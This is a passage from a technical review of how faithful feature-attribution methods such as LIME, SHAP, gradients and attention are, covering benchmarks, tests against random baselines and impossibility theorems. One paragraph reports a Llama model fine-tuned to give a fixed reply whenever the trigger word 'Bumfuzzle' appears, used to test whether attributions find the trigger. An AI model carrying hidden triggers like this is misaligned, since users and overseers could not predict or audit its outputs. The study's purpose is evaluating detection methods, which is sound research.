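In the negative class, s₁ and s₂ have opposite signs, so the slope of x₃ is as large in magnitude as the other two combined, and x₃ ranks first on every row. For example, if s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the slopes are −1, 1 and 2. In the positive class, x₃ never ranks first. It therefore ranks first on half of all rows, compared with a third for random rankings. If x₁ and x₂ are important in the reference and x₃ is not, the average ROC-AUC is 0.35, below the chance level of 0.5.

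LIME without bins gives the same ranking with unlimited copies, at any kernel width, as long as the model outputs the product itself and the coefficients are in original units. (Standardising the features lowers the coefficient of x₃, but only slightly if d varies much more than s₁ and s₂.) The ranking scores below chance because the reference doesn't count features the model uses to remove noise, not because of sampling noise or a poor choice of neighbourhood.

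### The case for a formal definition of correctness

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues argue more broadly from such examples that explanation methods can't be right or wrong until someone defines a correct explanation. They write that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so "importance" came to mean whatever LIME's algorithm computes.

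The statistical association property is a proposed minimum requirement for explanation methods. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. LIME lacks the property because it gives importance to x₂ in the two-feature example.

Their argument for the requirement starts from how people want to use explanations. A doctor wants to check whether a diagnosis rests on real symptoms, a scientist wants to find genes linked to a disease, and a bank's customer wants to know what to change. In their view, all of these people assume that the highlighted features are related to the outcome. A suppressor is not, and changing it in the real world has no effect on the outcome.

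Sometimes the feature doesn't even affect the prediction. In another of their examples, x₁ = y − x₂ and the model computes x₁ + x₂, which always equals y. Changing x₂ in the real world shifts x₁ by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the output stays the same. LIME changes x₂ while leaving x₁ alone, so it finds an effect that could never occur in practice.

They want researchers to begin with what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Theoretical analysis and tests on data with known answers should follow, with improvements such as robustness last. They accept that this will lead to several definitions of correctness for different uses.

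The association property also has weaknesses. It is only a necessary condition, so an attribution of all zeros satisfies it. It also considers each feature separately, so it misses features that are informative only in combination. In the XOR problem of XAI-TRIS, each shape is positive in half of the images in each class, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues write that their important pixels match the association criterion in all the problems with fixed shapes, but under that criterion the XOR problem would have no important pixels. The three-feature example has the same difficulty, because x₁ and x₂ are informative only as a pair, and each alone is as unrelated to the class as x₃ is.

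### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a different answer. They compare two versions of SHAP that differ in the same way as the two versions of the XAI-Bench metrics. They call one "true to the model" because it treats features as independent and so credits only those the model uses. They call the other "true to the data" because it fills in likely values and so spreads credit among correlated features. Like Liu and colleagues, they argue that the choice depends on the application, but they consider the "true to the model" version better for most uses.

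Both versions were tested on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default, and each applicant could set up to ten top-ranked features to their average values. Changing the features ranked highest by the version that was true to the model lowered the predicted risk much more than following the other version's ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model that version ranks features by exactly the change this test measures.

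In the second task, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Both versions found more of the 40 than random rankings did, and the version that was true to the data found the most. The model had used only some genes from each correlated group, and this version recovered others by spreading credit across the group.

The two-feature example shows the drawback of each approach. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the two classes are equally likely based on x₁ alone, and x₂ alone never helps predict the class. But x₂ = 1 means that the noise in x₁ is probably positive, so the signal is probably −1. Together, the two features make the negative class 99 percent likely. The model's score, x₁ − 0.8x₂, is −0.8.

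| Attribution for this row | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME without bins, original units | 1 | −0.8 |
| SHAP, true to the model | 0 | −0.8 |
| SHAP, true to the data | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Pattern | 1.36 | 0 |

Only Pattern meets Haufe and colleagues' requirement. The version of SHAP that is "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense fails it, because it still assigns importance to the suppressor when a prediction depends on both features. But Pattern's explanation of this row is misleading, because it gives all the importance to x₁, whose value of 0 provides no information about the class, and none to the feature that determined the prediction.

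Leaving out x₂ would also hide a practical risk. If a fault made the sensor that measures x₂ read 2 units too high, the model's accuracy would fall from 95 percent to 58 percent. An engineer responsible for the model needs to know that it depends on x₂, and LIME would show that. A medical researcher looking for signs of a disease would want x₂ left out, because studying it would waste time.

The two sides agree that different questions need different explanations, but they disagree about when explaining the model alone is enough. Chen and colleagues consider it sufficient for most purposes, while Haufe and colleagues consider it insufficient even for checking a model, because a large weight doesn't show whether the model uses a feature as evidence or to cancel noise. For example, a hiring model with a weight on sex might be discriminating, or it might be removing a difference between men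 and women that has nothing to do with job performance. LIME's coefficient could be the same in both cases. In June 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still described the choice between the two versions of SHAP as controversial.

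## Other explanation methods tested against chance

LIME's low scores could come from fitting a local surrogate, or any method that gives each feature a number could have the same problem. Testing methods without a surrogate, such as plain gradients and attention weights, helps to tell which. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that set how much it draws on each word as it processes a text, and people often read them as importance. Gradients and attention weights have both scored worse than randomly chosen words in some tests. A version of SHAP also scored worse than random on one XAI-Bench metric.

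### The top fifth of the words against 50 random sets

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made random attributions part of the score itself. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News), and pairs of sentences where the model decides how the second relates to the first (e-SNLI). The test has four steps:

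1. It keeps the 20 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) that the attribution ranks highest, and deletes the rest.
2. It measures how much of the model's prediction survives.
3. It does the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size.
4. It reports the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the attribution's set beat.

The formula for the second step is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{no words})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{no words})}$$

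where s is the model's score for its original prediction. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive and gives an empty text 0.50. Attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest, and those two words alone score 0.72. Retention is therefore 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. If that beats 46 of 50 random pairs, the win rate is 92 percent.

A random attribution should win about half the time, but ties don't count as wins, so chance is a little lower on very short texts. Five words make only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 random pairs will be "gorgeous" and "seductive" again. The best pair would therefore average a 90 percent win rate, and a random pair would average 45 percent. In a 20-word text with four words kept, ties are too rare to matter.

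The random sets provide a comparison, because removing almost anything can damage a prediction. Basu and Chakraborty also scored the steps of written reasoning by how much the output worsened without them. One Llama model got 0.95 out of 1 on a set of common-sense questions, but its result beat only 19 percent of random removals.

### Eighteen results below 50 percent

Seven models, four tasks and two kinds of attribution give 56 combinations. Under deletion, 18 of these had a win rate below 50 percent: 14 that used gradients and four that used attention. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random.

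Eighteen of the 56 attributions have win rates below 50 percent, but that count alone doesn't show that any are worse than chance, because about 28 would fall below 50 percent if all 56 were random. How far each one falls below 50 percent is better evidence. The published 95 percent intervals extend five or six points either way for win rates in this range. Eleven of the 18 are within six points of 50, so they may be at chance. The other seven, all gradient attributions, range from 29.5 to 42.6 percent and are probably below chance.

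Basu and Chakraborty found a reason for some of these failures. In several short reviews, the gradient ranked the opening "a" highest, above adjectives such as "gorgeous". In the four examples they show, the gradient's choice didn't beat any of the random sets. Random sets sometimes include an adjective, so a method that always picks an uninformative word will do worse than random, even if it doesn't use a surrogate.

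The lowest English score is weak evidence about gradients, though. It comes from GPT-2 on e-SNLI, where the model got between 31 and 34 percent of answers right, about the same as guessing among three answers. The gradient's win rate on this task also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 14.7 to 24.0 to 68.6 percent across three prompts. GPT-2's attention on French reviews has a win rate of 15.8 percent in one of the paper's tables and 49.0 percent in another, both with 20 percent of the tokens kept.

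Basu and Chakraborty also compared the attributions with words that people had marked as important on e-SNLI. For three models, overlap with these words had almost no correlation with the win rate (absolute value below 0.04). A test like the one on BERT, where LIME scored 0.255 against human marks, may therefore be a very weak measure of faithfulness for any method.

### Deleting words or replacing them

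A second version of the test replaces the words that the attribution ranks low with random words from other texts, leaving out any that give away a label. The film example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. Retention drops from 0.79 to 0.39 and the win rate from 92 to 68 percent, although the attribution is the same.

The largest change in the real results was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate was 86.4 percent under deletion and 42.6 percent under replacement. The random sets also went through replacement, so the drop wasn't simply due to a harsher test. The words that attention selected preserved the prediction when they stood alone, but not when unrelated words surrounded them. On the same model and task, gradients did about equally well under deletion (83.7 percent) and replacement (83.4 percent). The two methods therefore look about equally good under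 deletion but 41 points apart under replacement.

Most changes were much smaller. On the three tasks with short texts, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points. Switching versions moved five of the 28 attention results across 55 percent, the lowest level that Basu and Chakraborty count as positive evidence. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, possibly because deleting 80 percent of a long text leaves text that hardly resembles a review.

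The tests on the seven language models did not include LIME, but an appendix tests it on BERT, with 100 random sets of words per text. On short reviews, LIME was significantly better than random words for 11.4 percent of texts, while attention, gradients and integrated gradients were not significantly better for any. On long reviews, gradients were significantly better than random words for 57.4 percent of texts and attention for 33.2 percent, while LIME and integrated gradients were not significantly better for any.

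These zeros don't mean that a method did no better than chance. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If Basu and Chakraborty corrected for multiple testing across all 500 texts at once, a method would have to beat every random set on at least 50 texts before any text counted as significant. A random attribution would beat every set on about five texts, so a method that did so on 49 would be far better than random and still score 0 percent.

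### Bird photos with a planted clue

The ICE test has no reference attribution, because nobody knows which words the language models use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues altered the training data so that a model could be accurate only by using certain features (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2022). Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's creators, was on the team.

They started with photos of two similar bird species and randomly reassigned every label with equal odds, so nothing in the originals could predict the new labels. Then they altered a known region of every photo with a positive label by blurring the edges, darkening the centre, changing the colours of a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or putting a watermark somewhere in a fixed rectangle. A network that gets more than 95 percent of test photos right must be using that region. Of 100 networks they trained,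 70 reached this level.

The score is the share of total absolute importance that falls inside the region. It should be close to 100 percent. As in XAI-TRIS, the score expected by chance is the region's share of the image.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and GradCAM (which uses the network's internal responses to locate important areas). SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of the importance on the region when it covered 40 percent of the image. That is well above chance, as most methods' precision was in XAI-TRIS, but it leaves almost a third of the importance on pixels that couldn't have helped. They plot LIME's results without giving numbers, and conclude that no method was consistently close to 100 percent. According to the 2021 version of the paper, this SHAP was a gradient-based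 version, so its lead doesn't show how well Kernel SHAP, which resembles LIME, would do.

A correct ranking can score poorly here because noise adds up. Suppose LIME divides a photo into 50 segments, five of them in the altered region. If those five each have a coefficient of 0.1 and sampling noise gives the other 45 coefficients an average size of 0.01, LIME ranks all five segments first. But the region gets only 0.5 of a total of 0.95, or 53 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance.

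The saliency maps often located the watermark's position better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can recognise the negative class by the missing watermark, so the right answer is still the rectangle where it would have been. But LIME only paints over segments, which can hide a watermark and change the output but can't create a watermark. If a photo has no watermark and the network responds only to the watermark, its output hardly changes across the painted-over copies, and LIME's coefficients are mostly noise. We would then expect a score close to chance.

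*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) found a similar difference inside language models. Xie used a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to extract features from the model's activity, then applied attribution to those features on pairs of texts that differed only in added or deleted sentiment. Attribution located additions with a ROC-AUC of 0.792 but deletions with only 0.520, barely above chance, so missing information is hard to find for methods other than LIME too. The methods also agreed with each other much more closely than with the measured effects.

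### Attention on "a" and "the"

Zhou and colleagues did the same with beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with attention learned to classify over 97 percent of the reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles got 8.6 percent of the attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3 percent, still close to chance.

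In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, and those in the first half were uninformative. The informative articles got 12.0 percent of the attention and the uninformative ones 12.6 percent. Both figures were about three times each group's share of the words, so attention found articles better than chance but did not favor the informative ones.

Part of the problem may be that attention weights belong to positions rather than words. This network reads the whole review in both directions before it computes attention, so what it stores at the position of "beer" can include the fact that "the" came before it. A low weight on "the" therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the word.

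Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. In the simple version, nearly all of these models selected the articles about as well as possible, given how many words they were trained to select. In the split version, they selected almost nothing but articles, including some of the useless ones. These selections are not post-hoc explanations, because the classifier receives only the selected words.

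### Models that add up known contributions

The planted clues determine which features should get importance, but not how much. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models whose output is a sum of terms. Each term depends on one feature or a small group of features, so its exact contribution to any prediction is known. They generated 2,000 random formulas of this kind, and trained additive models on three tabular datasets and on small images of handwritten digits.

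LIME and SHAP give one number per feature, which can't be compared directly with a term that involves two features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore grouped features that share a term and compared the group totals. If a model contained the term x₁x₂, they compared the term's value with the sum of the explainer's numbers for x₁ and x₂. They measured the error by cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions are proportional and averages 1 for random lists with as many negative as positive values.

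On the trained models, LIME's error ranged from 0.062 to 0.949, so it was nearly perfect in one case and close to chance in another. SHAP's error was never above 0.049. On the random formulas, every explainer did worse as the number of features and the number and size of the interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the explainers eventually fail. LIME failed to run on many of the harder formulas, which made it seem to improve with more features.

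However, the comparison favors SHAP because of how Carmichael and Scheirer converted the explanations. Suppose age contributes 0.1 × (age − 40) to a prediction, the average age is 45 and the person is 50. The true contribution is 1 and the average contribution is 0.5, so a perfect SHAP value is the difference, 0.5. Carmichael and Scheirer add back the average of the *true* contribution and get 1. For LIME, they multiply the slope by the feature's value, which gives 0.1 × 50 = 5. LIME's slope is correct, but the remaining −4 is in the surrogate's intercept, which the comparison leaves out.

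Exact Shapley values would score perfectly on this test even with interactions, because the values in each group always add up to the group's total minus its average. SHAP's growing errors therefore probably come from estimating the values from a limited number of samples. The test only checks the total, so it can't show whether SHAP does the hard part, which is dividing an interaction sensibly between x₁ and x₂.

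### Networks with weights set by hand

For most of their tests in *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network performed one simple operation. They then measured the squared error of several attribution methods. For a plain weighted sum, LIME with an ordinary linear surrogate, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients all had an error of 0.000. The methods' errors differed on other operations.

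One network checks whether ten inputs are all true. If four are false, the reference attribution gives each of those four 0.5 and the rest 0. LIME's average error was 0.064. Lee and colleagues include no random baseline, but an attribution of all zeros would have an error of about 0.09 if each input is true half the time. LIME was therefore only somewhat better than all zeros, and Kernel SHAP, at 0.355, was much worse. Another method that estimates Shapley values, by sampling the order in which features join, had an error of only 0.010, so Kernel SHAP's high error seems to come from how it estimates Shapley values and not from the values themselves.

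In another network, some features cancel others. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the output and a second, the switch, cancels it. The reference gives the feature +1 and the switch −1. Shapley values average each one's effect over both orders of adding them. If the switch comes first, neither has any effect, so the averages are 0.5 and −0.5, and even exact Shapley values would have an error. LIME would also give 0.5 and −0.5 with many equally weighted copies, but its error was 0.179, compared with 0.055 for the sampled Shapley values. The reason is probably sampling noise, since the network has 20 features and Lee and colleagues used Captum, whose default is a few dozen copies. A version of LIME with a Lasso penalty, which shrinks noisy coefficients, cut the error to 0.092.

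They also fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Each method's score is roughly the share of positive importance it assigned to that word. LIME scored 0.367 and integrated gradients 0.040. Removing one word at a time scored 1.000, because a rule that depends on a single word is the easiest case for that method. On a second model, fine-tuned less aggressively, every method scored below 0.08, including word removal.

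The table compares LIME with two other methods on some of these tests. The last column gives the expected score of a random attribution or, for the ten-input network, of an all-zero attribution.

| Test | Better score | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Integrated gradients | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short reviews: texts significantly better than random words | higher | 11.4% | not tested | 0% | 0% |
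| BERT, long reviews: same measure | higher | 0% | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Additive network, reoffending data: cosine distance | lower | 0.062 | 0.001 | not tested | 1 |
| Additive curves, credit data: cosine distance | lower | 0.949 | 0.003 | not tested | 1 |
| Ten inputs all true: squared error | lower | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.000 | 0.09 |
| Trigger word: share of importance | higher | 0.367 | 0.135 | 0.040 | about 0 |

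No method scores best on every test. Integrated gradients is perfect on the ten-input network but finds almost nothing on the trigger-word test, possibly because it evaluates the model on inputs halfway between two words, which don't exist in real text. Kernel SHAP easily beats LIME on the additive models but loses to it on the two tests with known mechanisms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that models with the same attribution can behave very differently, so even perfect scores would leave some questions open.

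### When one setting decides the result

Settings can matter as much for other methods as the kernel width does for LIME. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a hand-built image network that counts pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is most common. Only pixels of those colours matter, and they all matter equally. A method passed if its F1 score was at least 0.5 out of 1.

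LIME's result depended on how it divided the image. It failed with the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm, passed with quickshift (the default in the official software), and passed even at a threshold of 0.6 with SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects. Integrated gradients was similarly sensitive to its reference input. It passed when that input had the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black, a common default. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, also passed only with the right colour. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

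The same network can be used to check tests that, like ICE, add or remove features. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by how well they found the pixels known to matter, then by their scores on a test that inserts the most important pixels first. The two rankings correlated at 0.42 when unfamiliar colours had no effect on the network's output. When such colours changed the output unpredictably, as they might in a trained network, the correlation fell to 0.02. For a test that deletes pixels, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The random sets in ICE partly correct for this effect because they also produce unfamiliar inputs, but they didn't prevent the 44-point gap between deleting words and replacing them.

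## Impossibility theorems: how far the failure generalises

The tests described so far each used particular models and data, so a better method or better settings might have avoided the low scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a limit that applies much more widely. For rich enough classes of models, a user who sees only the attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients or a similar method can't be sure of beating random guessing on questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their theorem doesn't cover LIME, but the same argument applies to LIME with its default settings for tabular data.

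### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and incomes in the training data range evenly from 0 to 100 thousand. An applicant who earns 62.5 thousand wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. Two possible models both give a score of income ÷ 100 below 50 thousand and above 75 thousand. In between, they follow straight lines through these points:

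| Income (thousands) | 50 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model A | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| Score, model B | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.75 |

Under model A a small raise helps the applicant, and under model B it hurts. Most explanations of the two scores are nevertheless the same or nearly the same:

| Importance of income | Model A | Model B |
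|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients, from an income of 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| LIME, default bins | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| LIME without bins, per thousand | 0.0105 | 0.0095 |
| Plain gradient, per thousand | 0.03 | −0.01 |

With a single feature, SHAP is the applicant's score minus the average score, 0.625 − 0.5. The bumps in the two models cancel out in that average. They also cancel out within the applicant's income bin, so LIME's default coefficients are identical for both models. (The LIME figures assume unlimited copies.) Only the plain gradient gives the right direction for both models.

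### A bound on true and false positives

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the model's output for the row minus its average output over some baseline data:

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is what it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. (For integrated gradients the baseline is usually a single reference input.)

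Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis could be that the output rises with income near the applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The user may apply any rule that turns the attribution into a decision, including a rule with some randomness. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever such model gives the lowest probability.
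- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the least favourable model.

The theorem is that every rule based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} \le 1 - \text{specificity}$$

The right-hand side is the highest false positive rate, so the guaranteed true positive rate can't exceed it. Ignoring the attribution and rejecting at random 30 percent of the time already gives a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

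The proof builds a pair of models like A and B:

1. Choose any two behaviours near the row, such as rising and falling.
2. For a model that uses one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as the output at the row minus the average output. Bend each model outside the neighbourhood until its average makes the attribution zero.
3. Linearity ensures that the attribution stays the same when the model has other inputs.
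4. The user's rule now receives the same attribution for both models, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability t for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − t and its sensitivity at most t.

The second step works for any attribution value, not just zero, so a large positive attribution is no safer than a small one. As a practical example, the paper cites researchers who used Shapley values to assess clinical trial eligibility rules and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow.

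The proof assumes a feature that varies continuously, baseline data outside the neighbourhood, and a sufficiently flexible class of models. ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, are flexible enough, but linear models are not. The 2016 text classifiers that used at most ten words had no continuous features, since each word was either present or absent. LIME's recall of over 90 percent on those classifiers is therefore consistent with the theorem.

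The theorem also can't explain scores below chance, because it limits how good a rule can be in the worst case. A reliably reversed ranking, like LIME's ROC-AUC of 0.255 on CoLA, would need a separate cause. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but satisfying them doesn't help answer the user's question. This conflicts with Sarpong and Commey's survey, which describes the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once.

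A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average error rate. They took models of the form axⁿ − x, drew a from a standard normal distribution, and explained the row x = 1. The sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time, which is high for such simple models but still better than a coin flip. The proof assumes that the feature averages zero, though the stated result omits this condition. Without that condition, the rate can be much lower, such as about 1 percent when n is 2 and the baseline is a single point at 0.9.

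### Is LIME complete and linear?

LIME is linear in one sense that differs from the theorem's. If the altered copies are fixed and there is no feature selection, its coefficients are a fixed matrix multiplied by the model's outputs:

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z + \lambda I_0)^{-1} Z^\top W\, \mathbf{f}$$

Z holds the ones and zeros for each copy, plus a column of ones for the intercept. W holds the weights, **f** holds the model's outputs, and I₀ is the identity matrix with a zero for the intercept. The model appears only in **f**, so LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. This no longer holds with feature selection, because the choice of features depends on the model's outputs.

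For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, the theorem's kind of linearity requires each feature's attribution to depend only on that feature's own function. LIME meets this requirement with default bins, unlimited copies and no penalty. Without bins it doesn't, at least at the default kernel width. In the cubic example, unused features widened the default kernel, which shrank the slope of x₁.

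LIME is not complete, however. Its coefficients add up to the surrogate's output for the row minus the surrogate's intercept, but the surrogate's output can differ from the model's, and the intercept can differ from the model's average output. In the loan example with income and debt, the coefficients 0.47 and 0.17 add up to 0.64, while the model's output minus its average is 0.9 − 0.3375, or about 0.56. SHAP's values for the same applicant, 0.394 and 0.169, do add up to that difference.

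Kernel SHAP is complete because of its weights. For a copy that keeps k of the d features, the weight is

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

This weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, so the surrogate must match the model exactly when no features or all features are present. With four features, the weights for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, so copies with one feature left count as much as copies with one feature missing. LIME's weights, by contrast, only decrease as more features change.

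The theorem as stated doesn't cover LIME, which the paper's appendix lists among the methods that lack the two properties, but LIME can fail in the same way. If a model uses only one feature, LIME's default coefficient is the average output inside the row's bin minus the average outside it. We can fix any behaviour near the row, then raise or lower the model's output in another bin until the coefficient reaches any chosen value. Two models that move in opposite directions near the row can therefore get identical lists of coefficients, and step 4 of the proof applies unchanged. More copies wouldn't help, because this argument already assumes unlimited copies.

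Plain gradients can also fail when the user has a particular change in mind, such as an extra thousand in income. A model can be flat exactly at the applicant's income and rise steeply just beside it. Its gradient is then zero, the same as for a model that ignores income. Bilodeau and colleagues write that a gradient can always be used to detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, but in their proof they choose how small the change is after fixing the model.

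### Experiments on trained networks

Networks trained on real data may behave better than ones built to fool a method. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three sets of images, with ten networks per dataset and 20 explained examples for each network. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then asked two questions:

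- Is the average output higher when the feature increases than when it decreases?
- Does changing the feature make the output vary more than in 80 percent of comparable cases?

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The paper shows these results as curves without summary scores, so LIME's advantage is hard to quantify.

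The version of LIME in these experiments was also unusual because it had no bins, drew only 100 copies from a normal distribution around the row, and fitted a surrogate with no intercept. Without an intercept, the coefficients reflect the level of the output as well as its slope. Suppose a model has one feature and the row is one standard deviation above the average, where the output is 0.8 and has a slope of −1. The paper's formula gives a coefficient of +0.33, which has the wrong sign. An ordinary fit with an intercept and no penalty would give −1. For images, 100 copies were also far too few when each feature was a single pixel, as in XAI-TRIS. The official software might therefore do better, although its default bins would create the problem described above.

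### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can query the model can enter an income of 67.5 thousand and see whether the score is 0.775 or 0.575, so the applicant who earns 62.5 thousand doesn't need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their theorem, which is that repeated queries can reliably answer a question once it is precise.

They prove this for the question of whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ of the row. Assume the output can't change faster than L per unit, and that any effect worth detecting reaches at least ε somewhere in that range. The user tries n random values and reports an effect if the output ever changes. This never gives a false alarm, and according to the paper its sensitivity is

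$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

When several features change together, the fraction is raised to the power of the number of features. The paper's example has ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Reaching a sensitivity of about 90 percent in this example takes roughly 20,000 queries.

That figure is too optimistic for the worst case. The formula assumes that the output differs from zero on both sides of its peak, but a peak at the very edge of the range has only one side. Each random query then succeeds with probability 0.2¹⁰ instead of 0.4¹⁰, and the user would need about 22 million queries. An evenly spaced grid needs only three values per feature to have a point close enough to any peak, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries would detect every such effect with certainty. For a single feature, three queries would be enough. LIME makes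 5,000 queries by default for one row of a table.

The main difficulty with this approach is that the constant L is usually unknown for a trained network, or known only as a very high upper bound. If L were 100 instead of 1, the single-feature question would take about 250 queries instead of three, and the ten-feature question would take too many to be practical.

### Eight methods that differ in their neighbourhoods

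Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, approach the problem from the other end. They show that eight popular attribution methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a linear model to the black-box model over some set of points. The methods differ in which points they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its gradients. These are six of the eight:

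| Method | Points used | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | features switched on or off, favouring copies close to the row | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | features switched on or off, with SHAP's weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | changes in output |
| SmoothGrad | the row plus normal noise | gradients |
| Plain gradients | the same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | gradients |
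| Integrated gradients | points on the line from zero to the row | gradients |

Explanations of the same prediction can disagree because each can be accurate for the points its own method uses and wrong for the points another method uses.

Their "no free lunch" theorem makes this precise. If the linear model that comes closest to the black-box model over the whole input space has a largest error of d, then any linear explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. They prove this by choosing a neighbourhood that includes the input where the explanation is least accurate.

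For model A, every straight line is off by at least 0.09 somewhere. The line with a slope of 0.03 is exact for incomes within 5 thousand of the applicant's. But if the applicant is considering a job that pays 20 thousand more, it predicts a score of 1.225, while the model would give 0.825. LIME without bins gives a slope of 0.0105, which is badly wrong for a small raise but almost exactly right for this large one. Which slope is the better explanation therefore depends on the size of the raise the applicant has in mind.

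This theorem is weaker than the first one because it guarantees only that an explanation fails somewhere, possibly in a region nobody asks about. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns the exact region the user wants to understand.

Han and colleagues also propose that, at minimum, an explanation should recover the black-box model when that model is linear. For continuous features, gradients and SmoothGrad do this, but LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. With a weight of 2 and a value of 3, the gradient is 2 and LIME's coefficient is 6. This applies to a version of LIME that replaces missing features with zero, not to LIME's default binning. The product correctly gives the effect of setting the feature to zero. However, methods that switch features on and off can miss effects entirely. If a model's output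 is a sine wave that is zero both at the row's value and at zero, switching the feature off changes nothing.

One of their experiments shows that the way researchers alter features when testing LIME can determine whether it outperforms other methods. They explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then altered the features each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when they set those features to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added normally distributed noise instead. The model and the explanations were the same in both tests.

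### Repairing the neighbourhood

This is encouraging for defenders of LIME. If a user specifies the neighbourhood, the best linear explanation is by definition the best linear fit there, and LIME can compute one. For the applicant considering a small raise, copies with incomes between 57.5 and 67.5 thousand would give slopes of 0.03 and −0.01, both exactly right. Several of the repairs described earlier also sample copies closer to the row.

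It is hard to know how far such an explanation holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* what a single explanation adds to what the user already knows. They start with every model the user considers possible that gives the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less able to fit random labels than the starting set was. The ability to fit random labels is a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is.

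| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearby input that gets a different label | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

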